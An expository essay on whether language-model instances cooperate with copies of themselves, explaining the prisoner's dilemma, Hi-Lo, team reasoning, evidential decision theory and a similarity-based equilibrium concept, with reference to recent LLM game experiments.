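# Do Language Models Reason as a Team with Their Own Copies?

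## What a copy is, and the games used to test cooperation

A large language model is a computer program that continues text, and the company that operates one normally runs it many times at once. Each run serves its own user and sees only its own conversation. More and more of these runs work as agents that buy, bargain, schedule or write code for someone, and an agent will sometimes find itself dealing with another run of the same model. Game theorists, philosophers and computer scientists have studied how a program should treat a copy of itself, and since about 2025 experiments have tested how language models actually treat theirs.

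In the simplest case, a researcher starts two instances of one model, explains the same game to both, and tells each to earn as many points as it can for itself. The game is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more by "defecting" whatever the other does, but both earn more if both "cooperate" than if both defect. The two instances play once and cannot exchange messages. Both cooperate, which raises the question of why they might do so.

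In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran nearly this experiment on thirteen models, telling every instance that its counterpart ran the same model. They scored each pair's joint payoff on a scale where 0 is the standard game-theoretic prediction and 1 is the best total the pair could reach. In the prisoner's dilemma, most of the smaller, openly downloadable models scored between 0.2 and 0.65, so they cooperated, but far from always.

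Cooperation mostly disappears when models are not told that the other player resembles them. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, told six models to maximise their own points in one-off dilemmas and gave them no such information. All the recent models defected nearly every time, and only GPT-4o, a model from 2024, cooperated about half the time. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, found the same pattern in a newer set of nine. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) puts the usual human cooperation rate in prisoner's dilemma studies between 20% and 50%. Every model in that comparison fell outside the range, either cooperating far more than people or not at all. So recent models do not cooperate with just anyone, and we need to explain how they use the information that the other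 player resembles them.

### What two instances share

In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) distinguish the model from what they call a virtual instance. The model is an architecture plus its weights, the numbers set by training. A virtual instance is that model running in a single conversation, on whatever hardware does the computing. As an instance reads, it stores a record of each token (a word or piece of a word) and uses those records to predict later tokens. Two instances use the same weights, but each builds its own records from its own text, and nothing passes between the two sets of records.

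Copies of a model therefore share everything that training left in the weights, including knowledge, habits of argument, and any leaning towards a particular move in a familiar game. The prisoner's dilemma is a very familiar one, and Tewolde and colleagues suspect that it is overrepresented in training text.

The rest can differ. One instance may work for a buyer and the other for a seller, with different instructions and documents. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, point out that people hardly ever face a copy of themselves, whereas software is routinely copied, and different people may well send copies of one agent to act for them. But an exact copy, according to Kundu and colleagues, would need the same base model, quantization (rounding the weights to save memory), surrounding software and prompt. They consider meetings between exact copies rare in practice.

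Even exact copies of a language model may choose differently, because at each step the model outputs a probability distribution over possible next tokens and the program draws one at random. Suppose a prompt leads a model to cooperate with probability 0.7. If two instances receive this prompt and draw independently, both will cooperate in 49% of games and both will defect in 9%. In the remaining 42%, one will defect while the other cooperates, even though their dispositions are identical.

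Operators can reduce the randomness with a setting called temperature. At temperature 0 the program always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should always produce the same answer. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that commercial services often give different answers even at this setting. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues attribute this to rounding. Computers round when they add, so the order of the additions slightly changes the total, and that order depends on how many other users' requests the server is handling in the same batch. When two tokens are almost equally probable, this small difference can change which one the program picks, and the answers diverge from that point.

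So having the same weights does not guarantee the same choice, and it may not be what leads a model to cooperate with its copy. In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven models and found that models cooperate as much with a stranger as with a copy when the other player's choices are correlated with their own.

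It is also unclear who the players are. *The Artificial Self* describes the instance, the model and the persona (the character the model plays) as coherent places to draw the boundary of an AI's identity. If the model is the agent, the opening case has a single player who moves twice, and cooperating on both moves is the better plan. But the points go to separate instances, often on behalf of separate users with separate interests. For that reason, each instance counts as a player in the experiments and in the definitions below.

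### The prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game

Each player picks an action without seeing what the other picks. The first number in each cell goes to the player who chooses the row, the second to the player who chooses the column.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Tewolde and colleagues and Kundu and colleagues both use these payoffs, which make a convenient standard matrix. A player who cooperates gives up 1 point, and the other player gains 2. Other papers use different numbers, but the game is a prisoner's dilemma as long as the four payoffs are in the same order.

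One action *strictly dominates* another if it earns a player more points against every possible choice by the other players. Defecting earns 3 points rather than 2 against a cooperator, and 1 rather than 0 against a defector, so it strictly dominates cooperating. A player who cares only about its own points can therefore choose to defect without guessing what the other player will do.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of actions, one for each player, in which nobody could gain by changing their own action alone. Mutual cooperation fails the test, because either player could move from 2 points to 3. If one cooperates and the other defects, the cooperator could move from 0 to 1. When both defect, a player who switches drops from 1 to 0, so both stay put. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium of the game, and it leaves each player with 1 point where 2 were available. (The definition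 also covers players who randomise between their actions. That makes no difference here, since any chance of cooperating costs the player points.)

The word "alone" matters in that definition because testing an equilibrium means changing one player's action while keeping the other's fixed. This seems harmless when the players are strangers, but much of the dispute is about whether it is valid when they are two runs of the same program.

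The public goods game extends the dilemma to more players. In the version that Tewolde and colleagues use, three players start with 1 point each and may either keep it or contribute it to a common pot. The pot grows by half and is then split equally among all three, whether or not they contributed. Each player ends with 1.5 points if everyone contributes and 1 point if nobody does. If only one player keeps the point, that player ends with 2 and the others with 1 each. If only one player contributes, that player ends with 0.5 and the others with 1.5 each. Each point contributed returns only half a point to the contributor, so keeping it is strictly dominant, just as defecting is in the two-player game.

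### Hi-Lo and the stag hunt

Standard theory gives an answer in the dilemma, though a bad one for both players. It gives none in the Hi-Lo game, which looks much easier. Two players each pick Hi or Lo. If both pick Hi, each gets 2; if both pick Lo, each gets 1; if they fail to match, neither gets anything. The players have no conflict of interest, and virtually everyone picks Hi in the experimental work that Colman and Gold (2017) review in *Team reasoning*.

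Yet both matches are Nash equilibria. If both players pick Lo, neither gains by switching alone, since that produces a mismatch. Hi does not dominate Lo either, because Lo is the better reply to Lo. If the other player picks Hi with probability p, the expected payoff is 2p for Hi and 1 − p for Lo, so Hi is better whenever p is above one third. A player therefore has reason to pick Hi only if it thinks the other is likely enough to pick Hi, and the other is in the same position, so the reasoning is circular.

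Colman and Gold call one natural repair a fallacy. It has a player who knows nothing about the other set p at one half, which gives Hi an average payoff of 1 and Lo 0.5. If this argument were sound, the other player, being equally rational, would follow it too and pick Hi for certain, which contradicts the starting assumption of one half. Their objection seems right for fully rational players who know each other to be rational, but it does not show that real players avoid the shortcut. A person or a program could start from a crude guess about the other side and pick Hi on that basis without detecting the contradiction.

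The conspicuousness of Hi gives a player a reason to choose it only if the other player will act on that conspicuousness too. In 1988 the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten addressed the problem more directly by adding a rule that rational players choose the equilibrium that is better for everyone, whenever there is one. Colman and Gold report that Harsanyi and Selten admitted the rule was a stopgap that explained nothing, and that Harsanyi abandoned it a few years later.

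The stag hunt adds risk to the same problem. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. In the version that Colman and Gold discuss, each gets 9 if both hunt the stag and 7 if both hunt hares. If they split up, the hare hunter gets 8 and the stag hunter gets nothing. Again there are two equilibria in which the hunters do the same thing, and the stag is better for both. If p is the chance that the other hunts the stag, a player gets 9p on average from hunting the stag and 7 + p from hunting a hare, so the stag is the better choice only if p is above seven eighths. A player who picks the hare may understand what would be best for both but be unsure what the other will do.

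### Three accounts, and a preference that looks like them

Three accounts could explain why the two instances in the opening case cooperated:

- **Team reasoning:** each instance asked what the two of them should do, found that mutual cooperation was best for the pair, and did its own part.
- **Evidential reasoning:** each instance took its own choice as a sign of what its copy would choose, so that cooperating was good news about the other's move.
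- **Reciprocity:** each instance cooperated because it expected the other player, or somebody looking on, to reward or punish it later.

A single act of cooperation is consistent with all of these explanations, including reciprocity. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that repetition is many game theorists' standard explanation for cooperation among people. Although the two instances met only once, a model can carry over a habit from repeated interactions or doubt that this round is the last. The two instances may also have reached the same move in different ways, since random sampling can make their reasoning differ.

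Altruism could also explain cooperation. Suppose each instance values a point for the other at some fraction w of a point for itself. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 2 + 2w and defecting is worth 3. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 3w and defecting is worth 1 + w. Cooperating is better in both cases if w is above one half, so an altruistic instance can choose it by ordinary dominance, without any special reasoning about copies or teams. With these payoffs, the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. The instruction to maximise one's own points is meant to rule out altruism, but it may not override values the model learned in training.

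The same altruism doesn't help in Hi-Lo. Matching on Hi becomes worth 2 + 2w to each player and matching on Lo 1 + w, while a mismatch is still worth nothing. Hi is still exactly twice as good as Lo and the threshold for p is still one third, so two perfect altruists get stuck in the same circular reasoning as two egoists. A player's preferences determine how much each outcome is worth to them, and their mode of reasoning is how they get from those values to an action. Hi-Lo is hard because of the reasoning. Colman and Gold's version of team reasoning changes both. The players want the best total for the group, but they reach Hi only because they also ask "what should we do?" instead of "what should I do, given what the other will do?"

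## Team reasoning, or asking what we should do

Colman and Gold illustrate Hi-Lo with a burning building. Fire has trapped two children in one room and a third child in another. A neighbour can reach either room in time, but can rescue anyone there only if a second neighbour, who has a fire extinguisher and came in a different way, goes to the same room. Both neighbours want to save as many children as possible, but each has a reason to go to the room with two children only if the other is going there.

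Most of us would head for the two children without hesitating, and if asked why, we would probably say it was obviously what the two of us should do. Theorists of team reasoning take this reply literally. David Hodgson first used Hi-Lo in 1967, in an argument about utilitarian ethics, and the economists Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach developed team reasoning into theories of how people play games. Bacharach died before finishing a book on the subject, which Sugden and the philosopher Natalie Gold edited and published in 2006.

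### From a group to an action

In ordinary game theory each player asks what it wants, and then what it should do to get it, given what the others will do. In Colman and Gold's wording, a team reasoner asks "What do we want?" and then "What should I do to play my part in achieving this?" Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Theories of Team Agency*, write this out as an argument that any one member of a group can go through alone:

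1. I am a member of this group.
2. Every member identifies with the group.
3. Every member wants the group's payoff to be as high as possible.
4. Exactly one combination of actions gives the group its highest payoff.

Therefore, I should do my part in that combination.

The last three premises must also be common knowledge, which means that every member knows them, knows that the others know them, and so on without end. Gold and Sugden define identifying with a group as thinking of it as one agent with one aim, and they do not include warmth or loyalty in the definition.

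In Hi-Lo the two players always receive the same amount, so we can treat that amount as the group's payoff. The best combination is for both to pick Hi, so each player picks Hi. Individual reasoning shows only that each player should pick Hi if they expect the other to pick Hi, and the other player's choice depends on the same condition. The team argument's conclusion doesn't depend on that condition. According to Gold and Sugden, the rationality of what each member does "derives from the rationality of the joint action of the team".

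The fourth premise limits the argument. Suppose two agents have to take different jobs, and it makes no difference which agent takes which. Two combinations then tie for best, so the argument doesn't determine which job either agent should take. If one combination is even slightly better, it implies a different job for each agent.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the players' interests conflict, so team reasoning needs a definition of what is good for the pair. The simplest choice is the average of the two payoffs. On the standard matrix, that average is 2 if both cooperate, 1.5 if only one does and 1 if neither does, so a team reasoner cooperates. The game theorist Ken Binmore called this kind of result "a wrong analysis of the wrong game". In his view, payoffs already include everything a player cares about. If defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, he argues, a rational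 player defects, and anyone who cooperates must have different payoffs from those in the matrix.

Gold and Sugden accept Binmore's argument for any player who takes itself to be an individual agent, but they reject the assumption that the agent has to be an individual. The numbers in the matrix record what each player wants for itself, and if the pair is the agent, the pair's payoffs matter instead. "I should defect" and "we should not both defect" are both sound conclusions, but they rest on incompatible premises about who is deciding. A person may feel drawn to both conclusions but cannot reason from both premises at once.

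### Why better motives are not enough

Giving the players kinder preferences does not solve Hi-Lo without a group agent. We have already seen that the players' reasoning remains circular even if they are altruistic, and *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* (Gold and Colman, 2018) shows that the same holds for any mixture of selfishness and altruism.

Other social motives also fail to explain why players pick Hi. Some economists explain cooperation by a dislike of unequal outcomes, but Hi-Lo has no unequal outcomes. Matthew Rabin proposed that people like to return kindness for kindness. But if both players pick Lo, each is doing the other as much good as it can given the other's choice, so neither has any unkindness to repay, and both picking Lo remains an equilibrium.

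The same problem can arise in a prisoner's dilemma. In an example from Gold and Sugden, each player gets 8 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 10 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If each player cares only about the average payoff, mutual cooperation is worth 8, mutual defection 6 and a mismatch 5. The players then face a form of Hi-Lo in which cooperating is Hi, and they still don't know whether to aim for both cooperating or both defecting.

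This does not happen on the standard matrix, because a sufficiently altruistic player does better by cooperating whatever the other does. So if a language model cooperates in an experiment with these payoffs, its cooperation doesn't show whether it is a team reasoner or an altruist.

### Bacharach: the other player may not be on the team

The premise that every member identifies with the group is a strong one, and Bacharach did not think that players of the prisoner's dilemma could count on it. He held that identification depends on a player's *frame*, the set of concepts the player uses to think about the situation, so a player whose frame lacks the concept "we" cannot team-reason.

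Bacharach compared the dilemma to the drawing that people can see as either a duck or a rabbit. The two positions are symmetrical and both players gain if both cooperate, which suggests a problem for "us". But a player might instead be struck by the thought that the other is "in a position to double-cross her", and then she may never think of the two of them as "we". Neither player is tempted to double-cross the other in Hi-Lo, so Bacharach expected that game to bring "we" to mind more reliably. Players do not choose which frame comes to mind in either game.

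Let w be the probability that a player sees the game as a problem for "us". (Bacharach wrote it as omega. It has nothing to do with the weight on another's points that the letter stood for earlier.) A player who does not see the game that way reasons as an individual and defects. Those who do see it that way know w, and they look for the best plan for whoever turns out to be on the team. Suppose the plan is that every team reasoner cooperates, and that the two players' frames are independent of each other. Then three things can happen:

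| Players who team-reason | Probability | Average payoff, standard matrix | Average payoff if a lone cooperator gets −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | w² | 2 | 2 |
| One | 2w(1 − w) | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Neither | (1 − w)² | 1 | 1 |

On the standard matrix, the plan to cooperate is worth 2w² + 3w(1 − w) + (1 − w)², which simplifies to 1 + w. The plan that everyone defects is worth 1, so cooperating is the better plan whenever w is above zero.

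Now lower the lone cooperator's payoff from 0 to −2 and leave the rest alone. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma. The cooperative plan is now worth 2w² + w(1 − w) + (1 − w)², or 2w² − w + 1, which beats 1 only if w exceeds one half. At w = 0.2, for example, the plan is worth 1.2 on the standard matrix but only 0.88 on the harsher one. A lone cooperator on the standard matrix gives up 1 point and hands the other player 2, so the pair comes out ahead even when one of them is taking a free ride. On the harsher matrix the lone cooperator gives up 3 points to hand over 2. (In neither game does it help to assign cooperation to only one of the two players.)

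This calculation evaluates the plan before anyone knows who will team-reason, but a player using the plan already knows that it is team-reasoning. If the player took that into account, the plan would be worth 0.5 + 1.5w on the harsher matrix, and the threshold would fall to one third. The formula in Gold and Sugden's account of Bacharach evaluates the plan without that knowledge, which gives a threshold of one half.

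Bacharach's team reasoner can expect far fewer points for itself than it would get by defecting. With w at 0.2 on the standard matrix, it expects 0.4 points instead of 1.4. Gold and Colman point out that in such a game it would cooperate even if it were certain that the other player would not. Bacharach saw nothing wrong with this, since a player who asks what is best for the pair has no reason to single out its own share.

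### Sugden: mutual advantage and assurance

Sugden objects to this, and in his theory no one knowingly makes a sacrifice for the team. In *Team reasoning and intentional cooperation for mutual benefit*, Sugden (2014) writes that team members "aim to achieve common interests, rather than maximising a common utility function". A gain for one member therefore can't make up for a loss to another. Gains and losses are measured against what each player could guarantee itself whatever the others did. On the standard matrix that is 1 point, which a player can secure by defecting. Mutual cooperation gives both players 2 and so serves a common interest. A player who cooperates alone gets 0, and the free rider's 3 points don't make up for that loss. Karpus and Radzvilas, in *Team Reasoning and a Measure of Mutual Advantage in Games*, propose a formal way to state a team's goal along these lines.

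Sugden also requires assurance, meaning that a player does its part only if it has reason to believe that the others identify with the group and will reason in the same way. Each player's commitment therefore refers to everyone else's, which may look circular. Gold and Sugden compare it to a treaty that comes into force once enough countries have ratified it. A country that ratifies early is committed but has nothing to do until enough others ratify. Assurance could come from a public announcement or from experience. For example, someone who lives where people routinely give directions to strangers has reason to expect help from the next person they ask.

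The two theories differ when a player is fairly sure, but not certain, that the other is team reasoning. Gold and Colman suggest that Sugden's condition amounts to requiring w = 1. If so, at w = 0.9 Bacharach's player cooperates on both matrices and Sugden's on neither. Lowering the lone cooperator's payoff can change the choice of Bacharach's player but not of Sugden's, who cooperates only when there is no risk of cooperating alone.

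Sugden's caution makes the theory easier to accept as an account of the dilemma, but the later version explains less about Hi-Lo. Sugden now allows a team to follow any established practice that leaves every member above the benchmark. In our Hi-Lo game the benchmark is two thirds of a point, the most a player can guarantee itself, which it does by picking Hi at random a third of the time. Matching on Lo gives each player 1 point, so a convention of playing Lo qualifies. Gold and Colman object that this version no longer singles out Hi. That seems a serious loss, because the reason for wanting the theory was to explain why Hi is the obvious choice. The later version does fit the fact that groups often stay with a convention that is merely good enough.

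For two copies of a model, the obvious candidate for assurance is the belief that "If I reason as a member of the team, so will my copy." But this is hard to reconcile with the claim that team reasoning is a separate account. Roth (2014) argues that for team reasoning to be fundamentally distinct from individual instrumental reasoning, the belief that the others are team reasoners must be rational without resting on evidence. An instance that infers its copy's reasoning from its own is relying on evidence, and it is the kind of evidence that the evidential account describes. A single choice could involve both kinds of reasoning, with team reasoning picking the plan and evidential reasoning supplying the confidence that the copy will follow it.

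### Does an individual have a reason to join?

Even if a player who identifies with the pair should cooperate, it still needs a reason to identify with the pair. Self-interest doesn't provide one in the dilemma, because a player scores one point less by cooperating than by defecting, whatever the other player does.

The philosopher Susan Hurley thought that a theory of rational choice should settle which unit should act. She argued that individuals can see that a group they belong to can bring about results they prefer to anything they could bring about alone. Gold and Colman sympathise but think the argument fails because it uses the individual's preferences to evaluate the group's results. Once we admit that agents exist at more than one level, we need a reason to use the individual's preferences as the standard.

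Gold and Colman argue that individuals' goals don't take priority over a team's just because individuals make the choices. Strictly speaking, each choice is made by the person as they are at that moment, and the same person can want different things tomorrow. If making the choice were enough to give someone's goals priority, the wishes of the moment would override the interests of the whole life, and few people accept that.

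The opposite strategy is to judge from no particular person's standpoint, as utilitarian ethics does. Donald Regan's theory tells everyone to cooperate with whoever else is cooperating to produce the best consequences overall. This gives a reason to join, but only to someone who already has moral aims. Nicholas Bardsley also observed that a person who asks "what am I to do, or what are we to do?" is already speaking in the first person singular. Gold and Colman conclude that the obstacles to a purely instrumental argument for joining probably can't be overcome.

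I think they are right to concede this if the aim is to tell a selfish player how to behave in the dilemma, since the objection then leaves that player defecting. The objection matters less for other purposes. Standard game theory doesn't justify its own unit of agency either, since it simply assumes that individuals are the agents. And to explain what players actually do, team reasoning needs only something that causes them to identify with the team, whether or not joining was rational. For a language model, that cause could be its training or a phrase in its prompt.

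### Does the theory bring back a group mind?

Some psychologists have objected that team reasoning revives the old idea of a group mind with thoughts beyond those of its members. They prefer the evidential account partly because it involves only individuals and what they expect of each other.

Gold and Sugden (2006), in *Collective Intentions and Team Agency*, reply that they are describing a way of reasoning that individual people can use, and are making no claim about what exists. The word "we" appears in the premises, but one person does the reasoning, and the resulting intention is a state of that person's mind. Two strangers who push a car together can reason like this, and nobody supposes that doing so creates a new mind. If the group has only one member, the argument becomes ordinary individual reasoning.

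Radzvilas and Karpus (2021), in *Team reasoning without a hive mind*, go further and argue that some branches of orthodox game theory already implicitly assume the theory's core principles. Gold and Colman point out that economists also routinely model firms, families and political parties as single agents. I think the objection fails as a charge of bad metaphysics, but it still gives us reason to require evidence, because a theorist who can freely choose who counts as the agent could explain almost any choice after the fact.

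Team reasoning does not require a single mind, although copies of one model are easier to describe that way because they share weights. Each instance would have to do the team reasoning separately, in its own conversation, and two instances of different models could do it equally well.

### Group identification in a language model

Gold and Sugden define identification by how a player conceives of the decision, so we can apply the term to a language model without settling whether the model feels anything. In this sense, an instance identifies with a group if it chooses by comparing combinations of actions according to their results for the group. Whether it does so depends on the computation that produces the choice, which the instance's written reasoning may not accurately describe.

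An instance may reason as a team with someone other than its copy. If it bargains for a buyer, it could treat itself and the buyer as "us" and leave the copy working for the seller outside the team. Team reasoning would then lead it to defect, because defecting is best for its side. An instruction to serve its own user may therefore change who is on the team without stopping the instance from using team reasoning.

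Psychologists can strengthen people's identification with a group by making a shared category conspicuous, for instance by telling a group of women that a study compares the sexes. Colman and Gold report that a threat from outsiders, or the promise of benefits from one's own group, has a stronger effect than similarity alone. An instance told that the other player runs the same model learns only that the two are similar. Wording may also matter. In notes for the unfinished book, Bacharach gave the example of asking "Would you like to dance?", which puts a "we" into the other person's frame. A prompt that calls the other player a partner could have the same effect.

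Copies may also violate the assumption in Bacharach's formula that the two players' frames are independent. Two instances that read the same prompt might tend to adopt the same frame, with either both or neither thinking in terms of "we". If their frames always matched, one would never cooperate alone. The cooperative plan would then be worth 1 + w on the harsher matrix as well as the standard one, and the threshold of one half would disappear. Experimenters would have to measure how closely the frames of two copies are correlated.

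A single choice of Hi, or a single act of cooperation, is very weak evidence of team reasoning. Gold and Sugden describe two pairs of players who all pick Hi. In one pair, each player thinks the other is equally likely to pick either option and chooses Hi for its higher expected payoff. In the other, each player does its part in the best joint plan. Only the second pair is team-reasoning, though the outcome is the same. Evidence of team reasoning therefore has to come from how a model's choices change from one game to another.

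One useful variation labels the two instances A and B and makes the pair's payoff highest when A takes one particular action and B takes a different one. A team reasoner takes the action that goes with its label, even though its copy will be doing something else. Another variation adds talk of "us" to the prompt while keeping the payoffs the same. If cooperation rises, that is weak evidence of identification, since such talk might also make the model more generous or more optimistic about the other player.

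Lahno and Lahno (2014), in *Team Reasoning as a Guide to Coordination*, derive two more signs of team reasoning from the theory. Suppose two players have both chosen red for many rounds, and the payoffs then change so that blue is better for both. Team reasoners should switch at once, because both can see that the best plan has changed, while a player who follows precedent will stay on red. Team reasoners should also disregard information that only one of them has, because a team cannot base its plan on something that some members don't know.

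People in Lahno and Lahno's experiment tended to do neither, so these tests are demanding. A model that kept choosing red would be stronger evidence against Bacharach's version than against Sugden's later one, which lets a team follow existing practice. A tester would have to write the earlier rounds into a language model's prompt, since a new instance has no memory of them.

Researchers can also measure group identification by asking about it. Thom, Afzal and Gold (2022), in *Testing team reasoning*, gave people a questionnaire called the Inclusion of Other in Self scale and found that their answers were related to how well they coordinated. An instance could fill in the same scale before a game, but its answer would be informative only if instances that reported more closeness went on to coordinate better.

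## Evidential reasoning, or treating one's own choice as a sign of the copy's

A player can also cooperate while caring only about its own points, without thinking of itself as part of a team. Suppose an instance is confident that its copy will make the same choice. If it cooperates, the copy probably will too, and the instance will get 2 points. If it defects, the copy probably will too, and it will get 1. Cooperating is therefore evidence that it will score higher, even though neither instance can affect what the other does. Philosophers have argued since 1969 about whether such evidence is a good reason to act, mostly by discussing Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about two boxes.

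### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented the puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published the first analysis of it. One box contains a thousand dollars. The other contains either a million dollars or nothing, and a player may take both boxes or only the second. A predictor with an excellent record has already put the million in the second box if it predicted that the player would take only that box, or left it empty if it predicted that the player would take both. Whatever the second box contains, taking both brings a thousand dollars more. Yet people who take only the second box nearly always leave with a million, while people who take both nearly always leave with a thousand.

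David Lewis argued in 1979 that the prisoner's dilemma is a version of Newcomb's problem. In Lewis's version, each prisoner may take a thousand dollars, and each also receives a million if the other prisoner leaves their thousand alone. The other prisoner's choice takes the place of the prediction. Lewis pointed out that an ideal way to predict what people will do is to make replicas of them, put the replicas in the same situation and watch. A replica's choice is a sign of the original's even if nobody uses it to make a prediction.

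The payoffs in the standard matrix can be split into two prizes in the same way. A player gets 1 point for defecting, plus 2 points if the other player cooperates, and adding these gives all four payoffs. The 1 point corresponds to the thousand dollars in Newcomb's problem and the 2 points to the million. But the second prize is only twice the first here, while in Newcomb's problem it is a thousand times as large. Taking one box is therefore the better bet on average if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. For cooperating to be the better bet in the standard matrix, the two players' choices must be much more closely connected.

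Lewis described the prisoner's dilemma as "two Newcomb Problems side by side, one per prisoner". Woodward (2006) quotes this thesis and rejects it in *Why Prisoners' Dilemma is Not a Newcomb Problem*. Sobel (1991), in *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas*, holds that some prisoner's dilemmas are Newcomb problems and others are not. That seems right, since the payoffs alone don't determine whether players should treat their own choice as a prediction of the other's. Two copies have an obvious reason to do so, while two strangers who know nothing about each other have no reason to.

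### Superrational players and twins

Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, argued that "superrational" players would cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. A superrational player assumes that the other players are superrational too, and that superrational players who face the same problem will reach the same answer. Two such players would therefore either both cooperate or both defect. Each does better if both cooperate, so a superrational player cooperates.

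The shared answer may involve chance. In one of Hofstadter's puzzles, a trillionaire tells twenty people, who may not talk to each other, that if exactly one of them sends a telegram, that person will get a billion dollars. If superrationality led them all to send one, or all to do nothing, nobody would win. Their best shared answer is for each to send a telegram with a probability of one in twenty. The chance that exactly one arrives is then about 38%, much lower than if they could pick a sender together.

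Hofstadter's assumption is demanding because it requires a single rational answer that everybody finds. Copies don't need this assumption, since they can reason badly and still reach the same answer by making the same mistakes. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes the extreme case, the *twin prisoner's dilemma*, with the standard payoff matrix. An AI agent plays a single round with conclusive proof that its opponent runs exactly the same decision procedure, and the question is whether it should cooperate if it is purely selfish.

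### Two formulas for expected value

The answer depends on which probabilities the agent uses. Let a be an act, o a move by the other player, and u(a, o) the points that the agent gets when the two are combined. The evidential value of an act is

V(a) = Σ P(o | a) · u(a, o)

where the sum runs over the other player's possible moves and P(o | a) is the probability of a move *given that the agent performs a*. The causal value is

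U(a) = Σ P(o) · u(a, o)

where P(o) is the same for every act, because the agent's act doesn't cause the other player's move. (Where an act does have effects on the other player, the causal formula counts them.)

Suppose the agent thinks the other player will cooperate with probability r. On the standard matrix, the causal value of cooperating is 2r and that of defecting is 1 + 2r. Defecting is better by 1 point whatever r is, which is the dominance argument again.

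The evidential formula uses p, the probability that the other player cooperates if the agent cooperates, and q, the probability that it cooperates if the agent defects. Cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 1 + 2q, so cooperating is better whenever p − q is above one half. For a perfect twin, p is 1 and q is 0, so cooperating is worth 2 and defecting is worth 1.

The evidential reason to cooperate depends on the gap between p and q. An agent that expects a very cooperative partner has no such reason if the partner would be equally cooperative whatever the agent chooses. With p and q both at 0.95, for example, cooperating is worth 1.9 and defecting 2.9.

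Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed in 2017, is a variant that treats copies as running one procedure. The agent asks which output of that procedure would turn out best, given that every copy returns the same output. In the twin dilemma, one output determines both moves, so the agent cooperates. The moves are linked logically, like the results of two calculators working out the same sum, and the agent ignores correlations that don't come from a shared procedure.

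### Two meanings of "60% similar"

Real copies are rarely identical, and an agent may know only that the other player is similar to it to some degree. A statement such as "the other agent is 60% similar to you" can be read in at least two ways, which lead to opposite choices under the standard payoff matrix.

On the first reading, 60% is the chance that the other player's move matches the agent's, whichever move the agent makes. The other player then cooperates with probability 0.6 if the agent cooperates and 0.4 if the agent defects, so the gap between p and q is only 0.2. In general, a matching chance of m gives a gap of 2m − 1, which exceeds one half when m is above 75%.

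On the second reading, 60% is the chance that the other player changes its move along with the agent. In the other 40% of cases, its move doesn't depend on the agent's. Those cases add the same amount to p and q, so the gap between them is 0.6. Cooperation has the higher expected payoff when the chance that the other player changes with the agent is above 50%.

| How the other player behaves | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
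|---|---|---|
| Matches the agent's move with probability 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Goes along with the agent with probability 0.6, otherwise defects | 1.2 | 1.0 |

On the first reading, a dissimilar player does the opposite of what the agent does, while on the second it chooses independently of the agent. Kundu and colleagues found both readings in the written reasoning of language models, with the second much more common. Their first prompt, which told a model only that it was X% similar to its opponent, produced at least three incompatible interpretations. They settled on a wording about how the two agents "reason and come to conclusions", which still doesn't specify what the other agent does when it isn't following the same reasoning.

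From here on, similarity, or b, has the second meaning. If a player loses c points by cooperating and the other player gains g, cooperating is worthwhile when b is above c/g. This threshold is 50% on the standard matrix. Kundu and colleagues also raised the gift from 2 points to 5 and to 10 while keeping the loss at 1, and the threshold fell to 20% and 10%.

An altruist follows the same rule. As shown earlier, a player who values the other's points at a fraction w of its own will cooperate on the standard matrix when w is above one half. An evidential reasoner with b at 0.6 and an altruist with w at 0.6 compare the two acts in exactly the same way, though the evidential reasoner doesn't care about the other player at all. Telling players that they are similar may not distinguish the two, because similarity can make people kinder as well as give them evidence about the other's choice. Kundu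 and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were more helpful to strangers who shared their birthday, even though a shared birthday is little evidence of how a stranger will choose.

### Similarity equilibrium

To test for a Nash equilibrium, we change one player's strategy and hold everybody else's fixed. Kundu and colleagues replace this test with one that allows for similarity. When one player considers a switch, each other player makes the same switch with probability b and stays put otherwise. If everyone is using strategy s and no switch would pay under this assumption, then s is a *similarity equilibrium*. For two players, the condition is

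u(s, s) ≥ u(s′, bs′ + (1 − b)s) for every alternative strategy s′

where the second entry on the right means that the other player uses s′ with probability b and s with probability 1 − b.

When both players defect on the standard matrix, each gets 1 point. A player who switches to cooperating gets 2 if the other switches too and 0 if not, for an average of 2b, which is an improvement if b is above one half. When both cooperate, each gets 2. A player who switches to defecting gets 1 if the other switches too and 3 if not, for an average of 3 − 2b, which is an improvement only if b is below one half. So mutual defection is the only similarity equilibrium when b is below one half, and mutual cooperation is the only one when b is above it. At exactly one half, every strategy is a similarity equilibrium.

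At b = 0 nobody else moves, so the test is the ordinary one for a Nash equilibrium. At b = 1 everyone moves together, so the equilibrium is whichever common strategy is best for the group. The concept applies to games in which the players' positions are interchangeable, and it compares only outcomes in which everyone uses the same strategy. In the telegram puzzle, b = 1 leads to the one-in-twenty lottery and its 38% chance of success, because the puzzle has no rule that would make one player act differently from the rest.

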